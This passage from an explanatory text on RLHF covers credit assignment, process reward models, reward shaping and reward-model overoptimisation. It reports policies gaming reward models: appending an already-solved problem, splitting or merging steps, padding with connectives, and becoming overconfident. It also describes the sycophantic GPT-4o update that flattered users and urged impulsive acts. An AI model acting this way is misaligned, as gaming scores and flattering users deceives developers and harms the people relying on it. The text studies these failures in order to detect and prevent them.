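Each method trained the policy on 1,024 new attempts, but the comparison isn't quite even because the value function had already learned from a much larger collection of earlier attempts that GRPO didn't use. The extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because fine-tuning the policy on the successful attempts in that collection reached only 13.0%. The evidence comes from one small model with pass-or-fail rewards and a fixed value function, so we don't yet know whether the method also works with learned rewards or over a long training run.

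### Dividing up the final score

Other methods keep the reward model and split its final score among the tokens. One of them, RED, credits each token with the change it causes in the reward model's score for the response so far. This makes sense only if those partial scores are meaningful. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, compared RED with plain GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The policy trained with RED won 13.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while the GRPO policy won 37.4%. This is probably because an ordinary reward model's partial scores are mostly noise, as Nikulkov found.

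A second approach, ABC, divides the score according to the reward model's attention weight on each token. A third, SCAR, uses Shapley values, which measure how much the score rises when a part is added, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a summary scores 0.5 with only the phrase "first real date", 0.3 with only "wants tips", 1.0 with both, and 0 with neither. "First real date" adds 0.5 if it is added first and 0.7 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.6. "Wants tips" gets the remaining 0.4.

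In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) doubt that finer credit is always better. People judge claims, instructions and tone, which are features of sentences, and they express one preference about the whole response. Splitting that preference into hundreds of token rewards can magnify the reward model's noise. Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives to measure how much the score depends on it, then uses those measurements to divide the score among the sentences. If the first of two sentences counts for three times as much as the second, a score of 0.8 is split into 0.6 and 0.2. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

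With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the resulting policy won 53% of its comparisons with standard RLHF, lost 36.5% and tied 10.5%. It beat the attention-based method by 51.5% to 38.0%. A version that adjusted only the token rewards was more likely to become unstable early in training at high learning rates, as Chen and colleagues had predicted. But the full method also beat a version that assigned credit only to whole sentences, by 54.5% to 35.4%, so dividing each sentence's share among its tokens was still useful.

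Hu and colleagues' own method, from October 2026, takes advantage of the fact that the reward comes from a neural network. The basic policy gradient never differentiates the reward, but a developer can differentiate a learned one. One backward pass through the frozen reward model estimates, for each position, whether making the sampled token more probable would raise the score. Call this estimate dₜ. The method then spreads the response's advantage A unevenly over its T tokens:

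Aₜ = A · T · softmax(A dₜ / τ)

The softmax turns the values for all the tokens into positive shares that add up to 1, and τ controls how uneven they are. Suppose a response has four tokens, with dₜ/τ equal to 0, 0, 1 and 0. If the response's advantage is +1, the tokens get +0.70, +0.70, +1.90 and +0.70. If it is −1, they get −1.19, −1.19, −0.44 and −1.19. Training therefore discourages the useful token in a bad response less than the others, but still discourages it, because each token's value always has the same sign as the response's advantage.

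For the same 14-billion-parameter base model, the AlpacaEval score rose from 37.4% with GRPO to 49.6% with this method, which took 6–9% more computing time across the experiments. Shuffling the weights among the tokens lowered the score to 32.6%, which shows that their placement mattered. The benefit depended on the starting model. For a version of the same model that had already been trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 72.8% to 73.7%, less than the variation between runs. The method also needs a reward model that uses the same tokenizer as the policy.

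Some methods assign credit without a reward model, for example by giving more weight to tokens to which the policy had assigned low probability. Lafuente-Mercado argues that these signals can fail under LoRA, which makes training less resource-intensive by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The token weights may then become nearly equal or concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens.

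### Scoring each step of the reasoning

A solution to a maths problem divides naturally into steps. A process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability q that the latest step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives log q as a possible reward for the step. A step with q = 0.9 gets a reward of −0.11, and one with q = 0.5 gets −0.69. The sum of the logs is the log of the product of the probabilities, so the total reward is roughly the log of the probability that every step is correct.

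Having people label each step is expensive. The most widely used dataset contains 800,000 human judgments of single steps but covers only 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). Rahman and colleagues replaced the people with a 32-billion-parameter model that checked every solution 16 times, and took a majority vote on each step. A PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 on a test of finding the first error in a solution, while one trained on labels from a checker that knew the correct answer scored 66.4. Knowing the answer made the checker's labels worse because it tended to accept flawed steps whenever the final result was right.

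A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with a process reward model (PRM) that explains its judgments averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained by checking answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. The policy received only the PRM's final verdict on each solution, applied equally to every token, so the experiment supports careful checking more than it supports step-level rewards.

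A second experiment did use the step judgments for credit. The update left out correct steps in failed solutions and incorrect steps in successful ones, which addresses Karpathy's complaint about wrong turns. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when the update used only the verdict. Two of those benchmarks have just 30 problems each, so solving two or three more problems could account for the difference.

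### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Intermediate rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each valid step earns 0.1. A five-step solution with the right answer earns 1.5, but twenty trivial but valid steps followed by a wrong answer earn 2. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also warns that repeated bonuses can have this effect.

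Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. The developer picks a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising each state is, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. For language models it is often 1. The potential Φ must be zero once the episode has ended. With γ = 1, the potentials of the states between the prompt and the end cancel in the total, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. This amount is the same for every response to that prompt, so the best policy stays the best even if the potential is a poor estimate.

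If the predictions from the four-token example serve as potentials, the added rewards are +0.1, −0.3, +0.5 and −0.7, which sum to −0.4. Adding the score of 1.0 at the last token turns the −0.7 into +0.3, so the shaped rewards equal the one-step advantages from before. A policy can't increase its total reward by writing text that only looks promising, because the last added reward cancels any earlier gains.

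If the learner credits each token with all the reward that follows it, the shaped total is the final score minus Φ(sₜ). This is the advantage with λ = 1, so the shaping does no more than a baseline. To learn faster, the learner has to give more weight to the immediate rewards than to the eventual outcome, which brings back the bias.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that the best actions also stay the same when the potential depends on the whole history so far, as long as the shaping and the return use the same discount. Papers differ on whether this guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a result that it does. *Length Value Model* (2026), which derives a potential from a response's expected remaining length, recommends keeping the potential fixed, because the standard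 guarantee no longer applies directly if it changes along with the policy. The potentials still cancel if the program adds and subtracts the same value for each state, but any value function fitted to the old rewards will be out of date.

The methods in this section satisfy the condition to different degrees:

| Method | Same best policy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value function with λ = 1 | Yes | The prediction is only a baseline |
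| Value function with λ below 1, including Manvi and colleagues' | Only if the predictions are accurate | The reward is unchanged, but errors bias the updates |
| Changes in partial scores (RED) | Yes, in principle | The partial score is the potential |
| Shares of the final score (ABC, SCAR, Chen and colleagues) | No guarantee | The total is unchanged, but a token's share depends on text that comes later |
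| Reward-model gradients (Hu and colleagues) | No guarantee | The method reweights the advantage and adds no reward |
| Step scores as bonuses | No | The number of steps affects the total |
| Changes in a PRM's estimate of final success | Yes, in principle | The estimate is the potential |

RED meets the condition but still did far worse than GRPO, because the guarantee covers which policy is best, not whether a noisy training run will find it. Common training methods also weaken the guarantee. *TACO* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, rewards the change in the expected outcome between two points in an attempt. This reward has the right form, but *TACO* acknowledges that with GRPO's normalisation, the theorem supports the design without being a strict guarantee.

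### How policies exploit step rewards

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems using only PRM scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9, but fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. The researchers attribute 43% of the increase in reward to style.

The results depended on how each PRM's scores became a reward. One PRM estimated the chance of final success, and the reward was its estimate after the last step. With this reward, the policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. The other PRM looked for the first error, and the reward was the lowest score of any step. Adding a step could never raise this reward, and the policy learned to write very little, which left few errors to find. This second PRM also still gave high scores to solutions that Tiwari and colleagues had paired with unrelated questions.

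They also searched for text that would inflate the scores of flawed solutions. Adding 100 tokens, typically connectives such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the average score given by a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from 0.24 to 0.95. Scores from two 7-billion-parameter PRMs rose much less. In the training experiment, the policy was too weak to solve many AIME problems, so it could gain little reward from sound reasoning. A stronger policy, or one also rewarded for correct final answers, might have exploited the PRM less.

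Rahman and colleagues saw three exploits, even though their PRM was good enough to improve the policy in other runs:

- The policy added an unrelated problem that it had already solved to the end of its answer. The PRM judged that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell to almost zero.
- When 40% of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. With one wrong step out of five, that part of the reward is 0.32. With one out of 21, it is 0.38.
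- When they divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its entire solution into a single step.

Strict formatting rules stopped the first exploit, and penalties tied to the number of steps countered the other two. Rewards based on counting can fail in other tasks too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that criticised responses earned a process reward when its criticisms matched those of people. Late in training, it kept repeating the same criticism, and its process reward rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first.

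A more general solution is to make the step reward conditional on the result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method for code, Posterior-GRPO, that rewards good reasoning only if the program runs correctly. The policy therefore gets no reward for plausible steps that lead to a failed program. But if every attempt fails, it gets no step reward at all, even though that is when the reward would be most useful.

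### When the policy almost never succeeds

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse and dense rewards for policies with different starting success rates. One task was to produce an exact line from a film, and the other was to solve a single AIME problem. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to raise the starting success rate for some policies and lower it to zero for others.

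| Task | Success before | After sparse reward | After "dense" reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film quote, 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.5% | 10.0% | Nearly 50% |
| AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, after training on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| AIME problem, after training against the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the film quote, the "dense" reward measured how many edits would turn the policy's output into the right line. The policy still received this reward only once, at the end, so the improvement came from scoring how close the output was. For the AIME problem, a language model gave partial credit for five parts of the known solution, and later parts earned much more credit than earlier ones. The policy could therefore improve its partial attempts before it could reliably complete a solution.

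Partial credit made results worse when success was already common. Policies that had practised the film quote produced the exact quote less often with the graded reward than with the pass-or-fail reward, probably because a near miss earned almost as much as an exact match.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never showed before. Their results support this for rare behaviour. But when they had suppressed the solution completely (last row), the average partial credit rose to about 0.6 and none of the 128 test attempts reached the answer. A low starting rate also does not always require a dense reward. A 7-billion-parameter model that began at 3.5% on the film quote reached 99.9% with a pass-or-fail reward alone.

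The AIME experiment trained and tested the policy on the same problem, and the researchers needed its solution to decide which steps deserved credit. A developer who has the solution can also use it as a demonstration. In the third row, a sparse reward with the demonstration worked almost as well as the dense reward.

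## Deciding how far to optimise, and seeing when the score misleads

The reward model's score is only an estimate of quality. Early in training, higher scores usually mean better responses. If training goes on too long, the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls. This is called overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. The reward curve doesn't show when this happens, so the developer needs another way to decide when to stop.

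### How the policy finds the reward model's errors

A reward model's score combines a response's true quality with an error, and the policy update can't separate the two. It reinforces a response that scores well by mistake as strongly as one that gets the same score for being good.

Random errors waste some of the training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out the case in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

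expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If true quality and the reward model's error vary equally, a summary that scores 2 points above average can be expected to be only 1 point better than average. But quality still rises with the score, so errors of this kind can't explain why quality eventually falls.

Quality falls when the policy starts producing responses unlike any that people compared. For example, among short summaries, the longer ones usually contain more useful details, so a reward model may learn that longer is better. If the comparisons include no rambling summaries, nothing in the data corrects this rule, and the policy can raise its score by rambling. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

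An error that is extremely rare at the start can still take over. Suppose ordinary summaries all score 0, but one in a million contains a phrase that the reward model wrongly scores 5. The ideal policy under the penalised objective multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/β). With a β of 1, the faulty summaries make up 0.015% of the total. With a β of 0.5 they make up 2.2%, and with 0.25, 99.8%. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the quality lost by training on an imperfect score grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

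### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This optimises against the reward model without changing the policy, and a larger n means stronger optimisation. Developers also use this method to test reward models.

The distance from the original policy follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. Any of the n draws could produce that response, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

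KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. It is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Reaching the 18 nats of the main summarising policy would take about 180 million summaries of each post.

The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that when some scores are tied, the formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence. For example, the reference policy with only three summaries writes the detailed one 20% of the time. With 16 tries, the program selects that summary 97% of the time, and the KL divergence is 1.47 nats rather than the 1.84 given by the formula.

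Best-of-n gains a lot of reward for each nat of KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average score that any policy could reach at a given KL divergence, for a safety task and a summarising task. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while policies trained with PPO and GRPO fell well short of it. But best-of-n requires the model to generate n responses every time someone uses it, whereas the extra computation for training is done only once.

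### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a very large number of judgments, because the differences are small and the developer needs a measurement at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the judge, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth.

Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold reward as they did so. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

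Two formulas fitted the gold reward well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

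Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5. The curve therefore peaks at a d of about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

| KL in nats | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 49 | 7 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

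Because the curve is flat near the top, stopping at 9 nats still gives 94% of the possible gain. At 148 nats, the policy is no better than it was before training.

A better reward model makes the peak higher and moves it much further out. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for reward models of all sizes, but β fell steadily as the models got larger. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises it from 1.79 to 3.09. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but going through the same comparisons four times brought none.

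A larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner. One with 6 billion parameters started out better and so gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its score and its gold reward was also about the same.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting quality, so the amount that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

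### What the KL penalty does and doesn't do

Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy earned a higher score from the small reward model at each KL divergence, but no more gold reward. The penalty only made the policy stop at a smaller KL divergence, much as ending training earlier would have done. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

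A large enough penalty can therefore prevent a fall in quality, but it also limits how much the policy improves. Coste, Anwar and colleagues saw this in a similar experiment with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty weight of 0.2, and the final policy was noticeably worse than it could have been.

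### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. The highest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL budget and M the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons limit the gain, and optimising harder can't raise it.

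This result comes from a simplified model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable for any given prompt. The starting policy chooses responses independently of their rewards. The proof then bounds the gain in two ways.

1. **The KL budget.** A policy that has moved only K nats from one that ignores the rewards can't favour good responses very much. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K).
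2. **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. At best, the policy picks the best of those 2pM, and the largest of that many normal draws is expected to exceed the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits apply, so the smaller one sets the ceiling. To show that a policy can get close to it, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a full ranking. A policy that picks the highest-ranked response from a random subset of about e^K of them comes within a constant factor of the ceiling. Noisy comparisons change the constant but not the form of the law.

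They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. With error-free labels and the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this n, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Across all three sizes, the √log M curve accounted for 97–99% with error-free labels. With noisy labels, which they tried only on the two smaller sizes, it accounted for about 95–96%.

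These fits are strong evidence that the returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on log M, without the square root, fit almost as well (99.0%), and it fit slightly better for the smallest reward model when the labels were noisy. Each fit also uses only ten reward models.

By this law, raising the ceiling with more data looks expensive. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √(12.6/8.0), or about 25%. At a dollar per comparison, the cost rises from $3,000 to $300,000. The improvement is larger if few responses in the data are relevant to each prompt. With p = 1%, the same calculation using log(1 + 2pM) gives about 45%.

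The theory is less precise about when to stop. With 300,000 comparisons, all relevant, its upper and lower limits put the useful KL budget between 6.7 and 13.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates ideal penalised training. They didn't train policies or use human judges. Reinforcement learning needs more KL for the same amount of optimisation, so its useful budget is probably larger.

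The proof also assumes the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. A developer who uses early answers to decide what to ask next, as in Asghari and colleagues' online method, may do better than the law predicts.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In these experiments, the gold model's labels are correct by definition. But with human feedback, the labels can favour the wrong behaviour, and a reward model that predicts them perfectly will favour it too. OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

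The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback, the model's memory of users, and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

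OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the ratings have half the weight of the primary signal, the honest answer still comes out 0.25 points ahead. At equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.5. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer the policy learns to give.

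OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release:

- Its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem.

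OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, both the reward and the trial will favour a flattering model.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

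OpenAI then announced that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even when the user trial looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases. These changes all concern how OpenAI detects a bad policy. In the post, OpenAI doesn't say how it would weight user ratings in future. It calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that tested the model with one change removed at a time.

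### Goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI traced the cause of a more recent, mostly harmless failure in more detail. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but it was larger with GPT-5.4.

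OpenAI found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared nearly 80 times as often per response as it did elsewhere. The company then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher.

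The model received this reward only when it was instructed to be nerdy, but the habit spread to responses without that instruction. One reason may be that OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so later models could learn to imitate a habit that began in reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many references to goblins, and also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

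OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training, so the company added an instruction to its coding agent to suppress the habit.

Developers can use the same comparison for any new habit they notice, checking each reward signal separately to see which one gives it higher scores. But someone has to notice the habit first. In this case, no test score had collapsed, and the investigation began with complaints from users.

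### Fresh human judgments

The most direct check is to have people compare the new policy's responses with those of an earlier version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends using human judgments that were not used in training, together with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. To check calibration, a developer can take pairs of responses whose scores differ by a certain amount and see whether people choose the higher-scoring response as often as the reward model predicts. High-scoring responses need the most attention because the policy moves towards them and reward models tend to be less accurate there.

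A few hundred comparisons can reveal a large fall in the policy's win rate. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a developer could detect a fall from 60% to 50% but not one from 60% to 58%. At Lambert's prices, 400 comparisons cost between $400 and $4,000, which a developer can afford at several points in a run.

Between these checks, a second reward model can serve as a warning. Anthropic tried this in 2022 by splitting its comparisons in half and training one reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward, and the other only measured the result. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved further from its starting point. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two models came from base models with the same pretraining data. They probably shared some errors,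 so the real gap may have been larger.

### Watching length and style

Length is easy to measure, and developers often subtract a penalty for it from the reward. The policy may then exploit another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against one of Liu and colleagues' reward models, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the responses, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

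Scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge hardly moved, so the test didn't reveal the problem. Tests on a fixed set of responses can miss it too. A developer can adjust a reward model until length no longer affects its scores on those responses, but the policy will then write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or makes the policy worse, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show which of these had happened.

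They recommend testing a correction on the responses it leads to, using either best-of-n or training, with at least two starting policies. The developer should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as correctness. This only covers features that someone thought to measure, and few developers would have thought to check how often a model mentions goblins.

### Using several reward models

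If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal a response that exploits one of them. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, with different random starting values and data order, and tried three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Here are three invented responses, with a multiple of 0.5:

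| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exploits one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Exploits all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average still ranks the response that exploits one model above the good response, but the two cautious methods don't. None of the three methods detects the response that exploits all five models.

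With 25% of the labels wrong, combining five small reward models improved the final gold reward of best-of-n by about 75% over a single model. The cautious ways of combining the models showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, but plain averaging did. PPO still overoptimised somewhat with the cautious methods until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. That weight was a twentieth of what a single model had needed, and the penalty didn't noticeably reduce performance.

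Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Combining models from different pretraining runs worked better than combining models that differed only in their fine-tuning, but it takes far more compute.

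Some errors survived even then, because all the reward models had learned the same preferences from the same data. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Shared errors probably explain why the two studies differ. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold model and the wrong labels were random, so each reward model could misread them differently. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, which have consistent biases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove both results in theory, showing that combining enough reward models removes the problem if their errors average out to zero, but not if the models share the same errors.

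### When to stop, and when to ask again

Early stopping is the easiest remedy. The developer saves copies of the policy during training, has people judge them, and keeps the best. The gold curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping a little early lowers the gold score only slightly. DeepSeek did something similar when it used its learned rewards for only the last 400 steps of R1's training. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward, so the errors remain for the next run.

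New comparisons on the current policy's outputs can correct some of them. The 2017 Pong policy, which learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, showed what can happen without them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the developer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the gold reward rises by

βd log k

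This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round can be added together. The second round adds βd log 2, or 0.69βd, while the fourth adds only 0.29βd.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports tests of four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a distance of about 200 nats and ended below its starting level. In later rounds, it stayed positive at similar distances. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

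Two of Wolf and colleagues' design choices mattered most. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting each round from the supervised policy was also the safest option. A policy that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering once it had overoptimised, partly because its responses had become less varied, so the new reward model had fewer distinct responses to compare. Restarting gives up the last policy's progress, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that with larger reward models, starting somewhere between the supervised policy and the last one might eventually work as well.

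These models were very small and the judge was another model, so the number of useful rounds may differ in practice. Meta used 14 rounds of comparisons for Llama 2, which suggests that developers of larger systems have found more rounds worthwhile.

### Training a fresh policy on the finished reward model

A policy can do well even when the final reward model is poor. If the two are trained together, the reward model only needs to be right about the policy's behaviour at each stage. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested finished reward models by freezing them and training a new policy from scratch on each one.

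In one experiment, McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated robot, HalfCheetah, to run. When they let the original policy train for longer between rounds of comparisons, with the number of comparisons unchanged, that policy improved, but new policies trained from scratch with the resulting reward model did worse. Most of the compared clips showed good running when training lasted 8 million steps in total, while those from a 1-million-step run covered a wider range. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model trained on mostly good clips had learned too little about bad running to guide a policy that couldn't yet run. This may also be one reason why Wolf and colleagues got better results when they kept the comparisons from earlier rounds.

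In a simpler test, the policy earned reward for staying inside one of two rooms. The original policies rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the other one, and some reward models accidentally gave parts of it very high scores. Several new policies went there and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, the accidental high scores shrank, and every new policy did at least as well as the original.

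Both tasks were simple and used a program as the judge, and the HalfCheetah result didn't recur in the two-room test. A new language policy would also start from a supervised model instead of random behaviour, so it would be less likely to begin with behaviour the comparisons never covered. The test is most useful for a developer who wants to reuse a reward model with a different policy. Malik and colleagues found that even top-scoring reward models sometimes brought no improvement in that situation.

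## Training on the comparisons without a separate reward model

A reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from the comparisons and from the pretrained model it started as. The policy starts from a similar pretrained model, so a developer could train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, a value function or sampling. This raises the question of whether there is any reason to fit a reward model.

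According to the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, processing data can't add information about whatever produced the data. This gives a reason to ask whether a separate reward model is necessary. A pollster's charts, for example, can't reveal more about the respondents than the raw survey answers, and they may reveal less. A reward model is likewise a processed version of the comparisons. It can score a million new summaries, but those scores contain no human judgments beyond the ones it was trained on. RLHF can therefore lose information about what people want between the comparisons and the policy, but it can't gain any.

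### Using the policy as its own reward model

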